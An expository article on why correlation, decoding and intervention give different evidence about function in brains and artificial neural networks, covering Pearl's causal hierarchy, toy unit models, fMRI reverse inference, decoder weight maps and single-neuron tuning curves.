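# Correlation and intervention as evidence of function in brains and neural networks

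## What it means to say that activity has a function

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks can both record what happens inside a system while it perceives, remembers or decides, and both find activity that correlates with a stimulus, a concept or a choice. Activity can vary with a behaviour without contributing to it, so a correlation alone does not establish that a brain area recognises faces, or that one layer of a language model (a network trained to predict text) detects harmful requests. Evidence about function can be correlational, which comes from watching the system run, or interventional, which comes from setting part of the system to a chosen state from outside and observing what changes downstream.

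A brain consists largely of neurons and their supporting cells. Neurons send brief electrical pulses (spikes) to one another across connections (synapses), and the strength of a connection determines how much one neuron affects the next. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a typical study records only a small subset of them (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023, *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*). Anatomists divide the brain into areas, such as the hippocampus, which matters for memory. Researchers can record single neurons with an electrode or track whole areas with a scanner that detects changes in blood oxygen.

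An artificial neural network is a series of calculations. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes on the resulting number, its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of layer l depend on those of the layer before it: a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾). The last layer is the output. An engineer with access to the network can read every activation and set any of them to any value, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The logic of the evidence is the same for both, so h can stand for the activity of whatever part is under study, whether a neuron, a brain area or a layer.

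### Four claims about activity

A researcher who reports that h "has to do with" faces may mean any of four things.

The activity h *correlates* with faces if it is, on average, higher or lower when a face is in view. Faces are *decodable* from h if an outside observer who sees only h can tell, better than chance and on new occasions, whether a face was there. The usual tool for decoding is a probe. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe, for both brain regions and network layers, as a model trained to find the best mapping between recorded activations and some independently defined feature. A probe can combine many units, so a feature may be decodable from a population in which no single unit correlates with it. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) shows that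 a decoder can also improve by using a unit that carries no information about the stimulus. If one unit responds to the stimulus plus some background fluctuation, and a second unit responds only to the fluctuation, the decoder does better by subtracting the second from the first.

Decodability describes what an observer can extract. A stock example in neuroscience is "decoding from the retina". Whatever the visual areas of the brain receive about a scene came through the eye, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could read the objects in the scene from retinal activity, although nobody thinks the retina recognises objects. Ivanova and colleagues point out that in any chain of processing stages, a feature that is decodable late in the chain is also decodable earlier.

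The third claim is that h is *causally relevant* to a behaviour, meaning that changing h changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. The fourth is that h has a particular *causal role*, meaning that it performs a particular operation in producing the behaviour, such as comparing two inputs or holding one in memory. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that research on artificial networks has tended to slide from one claim to the next, treating information that a probe can recover as information that the network uses, and evidence that a component matters as evidence of what it does. They add that neuroscientists had the same difficulties decades earlier.

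A system uses information if its later computation or its behaviour depends on that information. Silencing a part of the system can show that the part is causally relevant, but it does not show which of the many things decodable from that part the system uses, because silencing removes all of them together.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a three-level classification of causal questions that makes the difference between these claims precise (Pearl, 2018, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*).

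Questions of *association* are about what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, we can learn from sales records alone that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The notation is P(y | h), the probability of y on those occasions when h happened to take a certain value.

Questions of *intervention* are about what will happen if someone acts, such as how much a shop will sell if it doubles its price. Records of earlier price rises may mislead, since whatever drove the price up then may also have changed what customers wanted. Pearl writes P(y | do(h)) for the probability of y when someone sets h from outside the system.

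*Counterfactual* questions are about a particular case that has already happened. For example, Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary. What would he earn if he had finished? This is written P(y_h | h′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under h, given that h′ and y′ actually occurred.

The "do" refers to an intervention in a structural causal model, which is a list of assignments that each compute one variable from its direct causes plus some noise. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, explain that intervening on h means replacing its assignment with a constant and leaving the others unchanged. In a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects, this amounts to deleting every arrow into h, as *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes. After the intervention, h no longer depends on its usual causes, so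 if y still varies with h, h must influence y.

Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) named the scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data leave interventional and counterfactual quantities undetermined. For example, Weichwald and Peters describe two models of three variables that generate exactly the same observational data, so more recording would never tell them apart. Forcing the variable Z₁ to 3, however, leaves the average of Z₂ at 0 in one model and moves it to 1.5 in the other.

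Assumptions can sometimes stand in for the missing experiment. If z is the only common cause of h and y, if y does not influence h, and if the researcher has measured z, then

P(y | do(h)) = Σ_z P(y | h, z) P(z).

This means comparing occasions that share the same z, then averaging the results, weighted by how common each z is. The conclusion depends on the assumed diagram, and Pearl notes that in this case nothing in the data could confirm or refute the diagram.

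Some purposes don't require knowing the effects of an intervention. Weichwald and Peters observe that a doctor who wants to diagnose Alzheimer's disease early from brain scans needs only an association between the scans and the disease, whereas one who wants to slow the disease by stimulating the brain needs to know what stimulation would do.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how far claims about the insides of language models generalise, apply the three levels to activations. Their example is refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. Let y record whether the model refuses and h the activations of one layer. If P(y | h) differs from P(y), refusal is decodable from the layer. If P(y | do(h)) differs from the normal rate of refusal, intervening on the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but this does not establish that the layer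 is *the* mechanism of refusal. The counterfactual question is which change of activation would have made the model refuse a single prompt that got past its safeguards.

Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The figure is uncertain because this was a pilot study and the coding depended on how an annotator interpreted verbs such as "encodes". Still, it suggests that the wording of results is a poor guide to the level of evidence behind them.

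The gap between intervention and counterfactual is easier to overlook than the gap between correlation and intervention. Suppose an experimenter sets a unit to 0 on some trials and to 1 on others, and the output is "yes" half the time either way. The unit may have no effect. Or the output may copy the unit on some trials and reverse it on others, depending on a hidden coin toss, in which case changing the unit would have changed every outcome. The averages over trials are the same in both cases. Counterfactuals are easier to test in a network than in a brain, because an engineer can rerun a network on the same input with the same random numbers and alter one activation, while nobody can rerun a brain. Even so, Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable at present, and they stress that such claims need a model specifying which other variables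 stay fixed.

### How activity can track behaviour without causing it

Activity is *epiphenomenal* with respect to a behaviour if it varies with the stimulus or the behaviour but has no effect on that behaviour, though it may affect something else. Neuroscientists have long suspected that some brain activity is epiphenomenal. *Time Is of the Essence* describes a continuing debate over whether rhythmic, synchronised firing contributes to brain function or is a by-product of processes that do.

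According to a principle due to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, if two things depend on each other statistically, then one causes the other, something else causes both, or some combination of these holds. There are four ways that recorded neural activity can correlate with behaviour without influencing it.

The simplest reason a neuron's activity can correlate with a behaviour it does not help produce is *common input*. A stimulus, or a general state such as alertness, drives both the recorded neuron and the separate neurons that produce the behaviour. Experimenters can create a common input by accident. Lepperød and colleagues simulated three neurons and stimulated two of them with the same pulses of light. Only one of those two had a connection to the third, but a standard correlation analysis wrongly identified both as driving it. The light was a real intervention, but it acted on two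 neurons at once, and philosophers' conditions on a good intervention require a single target.

Recorded activity is on a *side branch* if it receives its signal from a part that drives the behaviour but passes nothing back. Weichwald and colleagues take an example from a review of emotional memory. The review reported that activity in the amygdala (an area that responds to emotional events) correlated with activity in the hippocampus, and took this to support the view that the amygdala strengthens memory by acting on the hippocampus. If the chain is amygdala → hippocampus → memory, amygdala activity should be related to memory, and that relation should vanish once hippocampal activity is known. Both predictions would also hold if the hippocampus drove memory and, separately, the amygdala, which would make the amygdala's activity a side branch.

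*Feedback from the decision* occurs when signals travel back to earlier stages of processing after a choice has formed. Activity in those stages then predicts the choice even among trials with identical stimuli. Because this may happen before any movement begins, showing that the activity preceded the movement does not rule out feedback.

A *downstream consequence* is activity that results from the behaviour itself. *Harnessing the power of neuroplasticity for intervention* cautions that when an animal learns to reach for food, the changes in its neurons may reflect the movements involved rather than the memory of the task. Consequences can be better predictors than causes. Weichwald and Peters construct a case in which X₁ causes Y, with as much noise as signal, and Y causes X₂, which is Y magnified tenfold plus a little noise. Y has a correlation of 0.71 with its cause, X₁, and 0.998 with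 its effect, X₂. A search for the best predictor of Y would therefore pick X₂, even though manipulating X₂ would not change Y.

Experimental design removes some of these possibilities. If an experimenter assigns stimuli at random, nothing in the brain caused them, so activity that varies with the stimulus must be an effect of it. The experimenter cannot assign the subject's choices, however, and Weichwald and colleagues conclude that activity which precedes a response and varies with it is only *potentially* a cause. Correlation is more useful for ruling causes out, because activity that does not vary with the response is not a cause unless two influences exactly cancel or the response depends on a combination of units that are each uninformative alone.

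### Two units and a choice

A unit can track a stimulus more closely than the unit that determines the output, yet have no effect on the output itself. Consider a toy system in which a stimulus s is +1 or −1 with equal probability on each trial. Unit A equals s plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Unit B equals s plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The output is +1 when A is positive, −1 when A is negative, and decided by a coin toss when A is zero. B does not feed into the output.

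A decoder that guesses +1 whenever a unit is positive is wrong on A only if the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, and on B only if it exceeds two, so it recovers s from A 84.1% of the time and from B 97.7% of the time. B has the same sign as the output when both units are right (0.841 × 0.977 = 82.2% of trials) or both are wrong (0.159 × 0.023 = 0.4%), which together make up 82.6% of trials. A decoder that uses both units does best when it weights B four times as heavily as A, and it then recovers s 98.7% of the time. Judged by how much information each unit carries about the stimulus, B looks like the important one.

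Now intervene. Fixing B at any value leaves the output exactly as it was. Setting A to zero reduces the output to guessing.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder recovers the stimulus | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Unit's sign agrees with the output | 100% | 82.6% |
| Choice probability (stimulus fixed) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Output correct after setting the unit to zero | 50% | 84.1% |

In Pearl's notation, P(output = +1 | B = 1) is 0.84, because the stimulus was almost certainly +1 if B is 1, and A is then positive 84% of the time. But P(output = +1 | do(B = 1)) is 0.5, because setting B to 1 doesn't make the stimulus any more likely to be +1. For A, both probabilities are 1, since the output is +1 whether A happened to equal 1 or an experimenter set it to 1.

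In this simple version, an observer can correctly determine B's effect on the output without intervening on B. The stimulus is the only common cause of B and the output, so the adjustment formula applies. Given B = 1, the output is +1 with probability 0.841 when s is +1 and 0.159 when s is −1, and the average over the two equally likely stimuli is 0.5. The table's third row supports the same conclusion using choice probability, which is the chance that a signal is higher on a randomly drawn trial with choice +1 than on one with choice −1 when the stimulus is the same. A value of 0.5 means the signal does not predict the choice. With s fixed, B varies only with its own noise, so its choice probability is 0.5.

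Both checks fail if B also receives a copy of the output at a quarter of its size, so that B = s + noise + 0.25 × output. B's choice probability rises to 0.76, so B now predicts the system's report among trials with identical stimuli. Fixing B still doesn't change the report, because the copy travels from the output to B. The adjustment formula assumes that the output does not influence B, so it now gives P(output = +1 | do(B = 1)) as 0.88, although the true value is still 0.5.

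The frequencies of s, A, B and the output can't reveal the mistake, because a second system with different causes could produce every combination of the four variables exactly as often. In this second system, s drives B, and s and B together drive A, with suitable noise. Such a system always exists because one can generate any set of joint frequencies by drawing s first, then B given s, then A given both, with the output following from A. In the second system, 0.88 is the correct answer and B is a cause of the choice. A recording fine enough to show that the extra activity in B starts only after the output would rule this system out. If only an average over the whole trial is available, the only way to tell the two systems apart is to fix B and check whether the output changes.

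Setting A to zero shows that A is causally relevant, but not what A does. If the system also has a unit G that normally equals 1 and multiplies A on its way to the output, the output is the sign of A × G. Setting G to zero also reduces the output to guessing, even though G carries no information about the stimulus. Finer interventions distinguish the two units' roles. Moving A from below zero to above it switches the output from −1 to +1 whatever the stimulus, while raising G from 1 to 2 has no effect. An account of the mechanism would need to include both roles, A carrying the evidence and G letting it reach the output, and explain how they fit together.

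The output also does not depend on everything that can be decoded from A. An observer can tell how reliable the choice is from the distance of A from zero. The odds that the stimulus was +1 are about 55 to 1 when A is 2, but only 3 to 2 when A is 0.2. Yet doubling A on every trial changes no output, so the system does not use this information about confidence, even though it cannot work without A.

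Calling A indispensable is a claim of *necessity*, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. *Sufficiency* means that activating or restoring a part is enough to produce the behaviour. In the original two-unit system, A is both necessary and sufficient for the system's choices, while G is necessary for accurate choices but cannot produce them without A. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* warns that even a well-established causal relation may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a function. Joshi and colleagues similarly complain that researchers show that changing a network component shifts the output, then describe that component as the only mechanism of the behaviour.

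That description can be wrong when there is a backup route. Consider the original wiring, without G or the copy of the output, but with an added rule that the output follows the sign of B whenever A is silent. In normal running, A still determines every choice, and pushing A up or down still controls the output. But silencing A raises accuracy from 84.1% to 97.7%, because the cleaner signal in B takes over. An experimenter who tested only for a loss of performance would conclude that A contributes nothing. Fixing B alone also has no effect while A is active. The output is reduced to guessing only when both units are silenced together.

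## What brain imaging shows about function

An observer of the two-unit toy system could read every unit exactly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a common way to track activity across a whole human brain during a task, gives a much coarser and slower record. Most fMRI experiments control what a person sees or does, but not what happens inside the brain.

### From blood oxygen to an activation map

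An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, not spikes. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, nearby blood vessels deliver more oxygen than the neurons consume. Blood's magnetic properties depend on how much oxygen it carries, so the scanner can detect this change, which researchers call the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Each image contains one number per *voxel*, a cube of tissue typically 2 or 3 millimetres on a side that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons.

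The fMRI signal peaks 3 to 6 seconds after neurons fire, according to *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues, 2019). Scanners usually take less than one image per second. Newer methods take up to ten per second, but faster imaging cannot remove the delay, because it comes from the blood supply. The signal is also faint. In grey matter it changes by 1 to 2% in a magnet of 1.5 to 2 tesla, and by 5 to 6% at 4 tesla.

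Researchers therefore repeat each condition many times and compare averages. Suppose participants see faces in some periods and houses in others. For each voxel, the analysis fits

signal(t) = β_face · f(t) + β_house · g(t) + noise,

where f and g are the BOLD responses one would expect if the voxel reacted to every face or every house. The contrast is β_face − β_house. Dividing it by its standard error gives a test statistic, and software colours the voxels where that statistic passes a threshold. A coloured patch on an activation map thus marks a reliable difference between two conditions. An area that works equally hard in both conditions stays blank.

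When conditions are randomly assigned, the difference in activity is an effect of the conditions, but it is harder to know which difference between the conditions caused it. Faces and strings of letters, for example, differ in shape, familiarity and how much attention they attract. Researchers often want to isolate a single mental process by subtraction. For example, they subtract the activity recorded while people look at a word from the activity recorded while they read it aloud, and attribute the remainder to speech. Haueis (2014), in *Meeting the brain on its own terms*, objects that this reasoning is circular because it assumes that the researcher already knows the component processes, that each process belongs to one area, and that signals only travel forward, so that adding speech doesn't change how the written word is processed. The subtraction will produce a tidy map even if these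 assumptions are false.

### Reverse inference

An activation map supports statements of the form "when people do this task, this area becomes active". Many papers argue in the other direction, inferring a mental process from activity in an area, which is called reverse inference. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of such reasoning and included his own papers in it. In one of his examples, researchers scanned rats and found that the striatum, an area associated with reward, was more active when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

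As a deduction this is invalid, because the striatum may become active for other reasons. As evidence it may still be worth something, and Bayes' rule says how much. Let C be the claim that a mental process took place and A the observation that the area was active. Then

P(C | A) = P(A | C) P(C) / [P(A | C) P(C) + P(A | not C) P(not C)].

The prior, P(C), is the probability of the process given the task alone. Observing activity in the area raises that probability only to the extent that the area is *selective*, meaning active more often when the process occurs than when it doesn't.

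Activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is a textbook basis for inferring that a person is using language. To estimate how selective that activity is for language, Poldrack searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activations within a 20-millimetre cube at that location.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
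| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). If the probability that a comparison involved language was 0.5 beforehand, activity raises it to 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) = 0.69. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two rates, is 2.3. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and a factor of 10 or more is strong evidence.

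A prior of 0.5 is also generous for many uses of reverse inference, since people tend to use it when an activation surprises them. With a prior of 0.2, the same activation raises the probability of language processing to only 0.36. A lack of activation is even weaker evidence. Four in five language comparisons did not activate Broca's area, so finding no activation there lowers even odds of language processing only to about 0.88 to 1.

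Larger regions also provide weaker evidence. Poldrack obtained a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The region researchers usually call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so the Bayes factor for many published inferences is probably closer to 1.7 than to 4.5.

These figures depend on what researchers had chosen to study and on the database's crude categories, in which "language" is a single heading. Poldrack later noted that the base rates needed for the calculation were hard to get until large collections of results existed. Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced the NeuroSynth project in 2011 to address this problem. Its software extracts frequently used words and reported brain coordinates from thousands of published articles, and estimates how strongly activity at each location predicts each word. Poldrack and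 Yarkoni (2016) combine such tools with work on an *ontology*, a formal list of the mental processes that researchers assume to exist and the relations between them.

Larger databases give better estimates of an area's selectivity, but if the area is active during many processes, its activity remains weak evidence for any one of them. The frequent use of a word in an article is also imperfect evidence that the process it names took place in the people scanned. Even a perfect reverse inference would not establish an area's function. An area on a side branch of the language system could be active whenever people use language, and at no other time, yet contribute nothing to language use.

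### Decoding from many voxels

A contrast treats voxels one at a time or averages them over a region. Decoding, also called multivariate pattern analysis, uses the pattern across them. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the usual procedure with an experiment in which people look at stripes of two orientations. If the region of interest has N voxels, each trial gives N numbers and so marks a point in a space of N dimensions. A linear classifier looks for a flat boundary with one orientation on each side:

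w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N = c,

where x_i is the activity of voxel i and w_i its weight. The researcher fits the weights on part of the data and tests them on the rest, then repeats this until every part has served as the test. If the average accuracy beats chance, the orientation is decodable from the region.

Decoding patterns of brain activity can reveal information that averaging hides. The fusiform face area, a small area on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds so strongly to faces that many researchers took it for a dedicated face-processing module. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues showed that they could still decode faces from the surrounding visual cortex after leaving that area out. The brain may therefore use a widely distributed pattern to recognise faces, or it may ignore the information outside the face area. Testing which is true requires an intervention, such as electrically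 stimulating the face area.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that decodability is a poor guide to what a region represents, because researchers rarely know which information the classifier uses. They use the primary visual cortex (V1) as an example, where the biology is best understood. V1 neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, which are too fine for ordinary voxels to resolve. Classifiers can still decode orientation from V1, and there are at least three rival explanations: voxels may happen to contain slightly more columns of one kind, V1's map of the visual field may be biased towards lines that point to the field's centre, or the classifier may pick up the edges of the striped patch. If either of the last two explanations is right, the classifier is not detecting the columns at all.

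Most neurons in area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet with fMRI, motion direction can be decoded more accurately from V1. This seems to be because V1's responses have a large-scale bias that voxels can capture and that MT+ lacks. So an area can have high decoding accuracy for a feature without being specialised for it, and low accuracy does not show that the information is missing.

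### Why decoder weights do not locate the signal

A classifier assigns a weight to every voxel, and it is tempting to draw a map of the weights and read the large ones as the places where the information is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this fails. As in the earlier case of a unit that carries only background fluctuation, let s be the signal of interest and d a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, that reaches both of two measurement channels:

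x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The disturbance may be so strong that s is hard to estimate from x₁ alone. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so the best linear decoder has weights (1, −1) and recovers the signal perfectly. It weights the second channel as heavily as the first, although the second channel contains no signal.

A decoder can even give the larger weight to the channel that looks useless. In another of their examples, the two conditions shift the average of x₁ but not of x₂, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for x₁ and practically zero for x₂. The best decoder reaches 0.92 by weighting x₂ twice as heavily as x₁. The same thing happens across time. A decoder detecting whether a stimulus appeared may subtract activity before the stimulus from activity after it, which puts a heavy weight on a moment before there was anything to detect.

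The opposite error is also possible, because a channel that carries the signal can receive a small weight. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide which tissue to spare and might therefore cut the wrong area and miss the right one.

For linear decoders they offer a remedy. A decoder is a *backward* model, which computes the signal from the measurements. A *forward* model describes how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement. One can convert the weights w into such a pattern a with a formula that *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings of neural activity* applies to a speech decoder to see which cortical areas contributed:

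a = Σ_x w / var(ŝ),

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the measurements and ŝ the decoder's output. In the example with the heartbeat, suppose s and d are independent. The covariance of x₁ with x₁ − x₂ is then var(s), and the covariance of x₂ with x₁ − x₂ is zero. Dividing by var(ŝ) = var(s) gives a = (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel only. The converted pattern is easier to read than the weights, but it says where activity goes along with the signal, as an ordinary contrast does. It cannot say whether the brain uses that activity.

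### What each kind of result permits

Weichwald and colleagues worked out which causal conclusions follow from forward and backward models, linear or not, which they call encoding and decoding models. Activity at a given place is *relevant for encoding* if it varies with the experimental condition. It is *relevant for decoding* if removing it from the recorded data makes the best possible decoder worse. The condition can be a stimulus, which the experimenter sets before the brain activity occurs, or a response, which follows the activity and which nobody can assign.

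| Relevant for encoding? | Relevant for decoding? | Condition is a stimulus | Condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
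| No | Yes | Context | Context |
| No | No | Neither effect nor context | Neither cause nor context |

A decoding result alone is inconclusive in both kinds of experiment. If the stimulus drives X₁ and X₁ drives X₂, then X₂ is an effect of the stimulus, but the decoder can drop it because X₁ already contains all the information about the stimulus that X₂ could add. A decoder can also rely on activity that the stimulus does not affect, as it does with Haufe's second channel. Weichwald and colleagues say such activity provides "context".

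A researcher can learn more by combining both models than from either alone. In the earlier example, if amygdala activity gave no further information about memory once hippocampal activity was known, it would follow that the amygdala is not a *direct* cause of memory.

Weichwald and colleagues also applied the rules to recordings from scalp electrodes (EEG), which track electrical activity quickly but locate it poorly. A display instructed eighteen men to alternate between resting and planning a reaching movement. Rhythms in higher areas such as the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex varied with the instruction but were unnecessary for decoding it, which suggests that the instruction affected these areas only through other areas. Slower rhythms over the motor or the visual cortex, at 8 to 14 cycles per second, appeared to be direct effects of the instruction.

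These conclusions hold only if no two influences cancel exactly and the researcher detects every dependence that exists. With a limited number of trials, a researcher can easily miss a weak contribution to decoding and mistake a direct effect for an indirect one. An effect described as direct is also direct only relative to the places recorded. None of the rules lets a researcher conclude from imaging alone that activity causes a response, because that would also require assuming that the recording includes every common cause.

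### Patterns that predict behaviour

Some researchers have tested whether a decodable pattern predicts how a decision turns out, as it should if the brain uses the pattern to make that decision. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) could decode an object's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to object shape. But only the lateral occipital cortex had a stronger pattern when participants answered correctly than when they answered wrongly.

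Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used reaction times instead. A picture is a clear case for the classifier if its activity pattern lies far from the boundary between "animate" and "inanimate". If the brain uses a similar boundary on the same activity, people should categorise that picture quickly. Distance from the boundary should therefore correlate negatively with reaction time.

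They tested this in two existing sets of scans, each from 15 people, one with 92 pictures and the other with 118. They moved a small window through the brain and at each position trained a classifier, measured its accuracy and correlated the distances with reaction times.

| Distinction | Voxels with significant decoding | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first set | 11,745 | 6,410 (animate pictures) |
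| Animate or inanimate, second set | 8,824 | 2,015 (animate pictures) |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 (faces) |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

For inanimate pictures, no voxel predicted reaction times. The share of voxels that did predict them increased along the pathway from early visual cortex into the temporal lobe, which fits the common view that this pathway gradually puts objects into a form suited to recognition. The comparison between humans and animals gives the strongest reason not to assume that the brain uses all the information that can be decoded from it. Thousands of voxels distinguished the two categories, but none of them predicted how quickly people told them apart.

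A voxel that predicts reaction times may still play no part in the decision, and Grootswagers and colleagues state that their method does not imply a causal link. The reaction times came from other people recruited online, 50 for each distinction, and the people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task. The correlation therefore links clear patterns in one group's brains to quick categorisation of the same pictures by another group. A sharp photograph of a typical dog could produce both effects through separate processes. Comparing correct and incorrect trials in the same person, as Williams and colleagues did, removes some of these worries. But a common input, such as a lapse of attention, could still affect both the pattern and the response, or the decision could feed back into the pattern.

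### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels that responded significantly to the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) traces the result to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons and reports similar artefacts in artificial networks with random weights.

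If a researcher tests 10,000 voxels of pure noise and accepts any result that would occur by chance once in a thousand tests, about ten voxels will pass. One correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, the threshold for each voxel becomes 0.05 / 10,000, or five in a million.

The salmon study, sometimes cited against brain imaging as a whole, illustrates a different problem from the main one in this section. The fish's activity had no association with the photographs, so a proper statistical correction removes the finding, and a second scan would be unlikely to reproduce it. When activity in a brain area correlates with a choice because attention drives both, the association is real. Statistical correction does not remove it, and more data only make it more certain. Researchers need correct statistics before they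 can interpret an association, but those statistics do not establish what it means.

Thresholds can also hide real effects. Haueis points out that in a brain where every neuron connects at least weakly to every other, a task probably has some effect nearly everywhere. A map with a strict threshold then shows only the largest and most reliable effects, so a blank area is not evidence that the area is uninvolved.

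### Inferring causes from timing and models

Experimenters who cannot intervene might still infer the direction of causation from the timing of activity. They can test for *Granger causality* from area X to area Y by checking whether X's past activity improves predictions of Y's activity based on Y's own past. Granger causality matches causation in Pearl's sense only if the analysis includes every area that drives both X and Y, and if the measurements preserve the order of events.

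fMRI puts that order at risk. Suppose X excites Y with a delay of 0.05 seconds, but the blood response takes 5 seconds to peak in X and 4 seconds in Y. The signal from Y then peaks 0.95 seconds *before* the signal from X, and the analysis may conclude that Y drives X. Since the delay of the blood response does differ between regions and between people, Bielczyk and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle. They mention simulations in which sampling more often than every tenth of a second might overcome it. Another option is to reconstruct the neural activity from the blood signal before the analysis, but the reconstruction can be very noisy.

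*Dynamic causal modelling* builds the blood response into the analysis. The researcher writes down equations for hidden neural activity z, in the standard form

dz/dt = (A + Σ_j u_j B_j) z + C u.

Here u stands for the experimental conditions, A for the influence of each area on the others, B_j for how condition j changes those influences, and C for where the conditions enter the system. A second set of equations predicts the BOLD signal from z. The researcher compares several such models with different connections to find which explains the data best, after a penalty for complexity.

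The method can therefore represent feedback and regional differences in the blood response, which simple comparisons of timing cannot. But it only identifies the best of the models the researcher proposed. If all of them omit an area that drives two others, comparing them will not reveal the omission. The equations for neural activity and blood flow also have to be roughly right.

Smith and colleagues tested many methods of this kind on artificial data with known connections. Bielczyk and colleagues report that most struggled to do better than chance, even though the networks had few connections and the noise was lower than in real recordings. The test does not show how good dynamic causal modelling is, because Smith and colleagues generated the data with that method's own equations, which would have given it an unfair advantage. All the methods did worse when the boundaries of the areas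 were drawn slightly wrong, so that signals from neighbouring areas mixed. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* concludes that neither Granger causality nor dynamic causal modelling can replace perturbing the brain, and that perturbation is often needed to check their results. Both methods seem most useful for narrowing down which connections are worth testing.

### What imaging does establish

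With randomly assigned stimuli and sound statistics, imaging can establish effects *on* the brain.

Successful decoding on new data also shows that information about the stimulus reaches the region, or at least its blood signal, in a form that a simple classifier can extract. That can rule out a theory in which the information never gets there. But the information may be present even when decoding is weak, as with motion in MT+.

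Researchers can also use imaging to choose between psychological theories without assigning a function to any brain area. Henson (2006) calls this "forward inference". Suppose one theory is that recognising a face and finding it vaguely familiar are a single process at different strengths, and another is that they are two processes. If the two experiences go with qualitatively different patterns across the brain, rather than more or less of the same pattern, that is evidence for two processes. This inference assumes that the same process produces the same pattern each time, but it doesn't require knowing what any part of the pattern does.

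When researchers test whether a brain area contributes to behaviour, imaging also helps them choose where to intervene and confirm that the intervention reached its target.

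## What recordings from single neurons show about function

A fine electrode beside a neuron records each spike as it happens, which avoids the delay and much of the blurring of brain imaging. But a neuron may respond to only one kind of stimulus and still contribute nothing to the animal's perception of it.

### Tuning curves

A *tuning curve* shows how a neuron's firing rate depends on some property of a stimulus. The experimenter presents each value of the property many times in random order, and for each value s plots

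f(s) = average spikes per second when the stimulus is s.

Many neurons in the middle temporal area (MT, or V5) of the visual cortex are tuned to motion. A typical MT neuron fires fastest when dots drift in its preferred direction, more slowly as the dots' direction turns away from it, and slowest near the opposite direction.

Because the experimenter chooses the stimuli, a tuning curve shows that the stimulus affects the neuron, but it does not measure what the neuron's spikes affect. A selective response to rightward motion is therefore not enough to show that the neuron's function is to detect rightward motion. The same limit applies to a unit in an artificial network that responds to a single concept.

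Some tuning has no counterpart in perception. Many neurons in visual cortex respond to binocular disparity, the small difference in an object's position between the two eyes' images, which helps people judge depth. In an "anti-correlated" pattern, every dark dot in one eye's image corresponds to a light dot in the other's. Neurons remain tuned to the disparity of these patterns, but Cicmil and Krug (2015) point out in *Playing the electric light orchestra* that viewers see no coherent depth in them.

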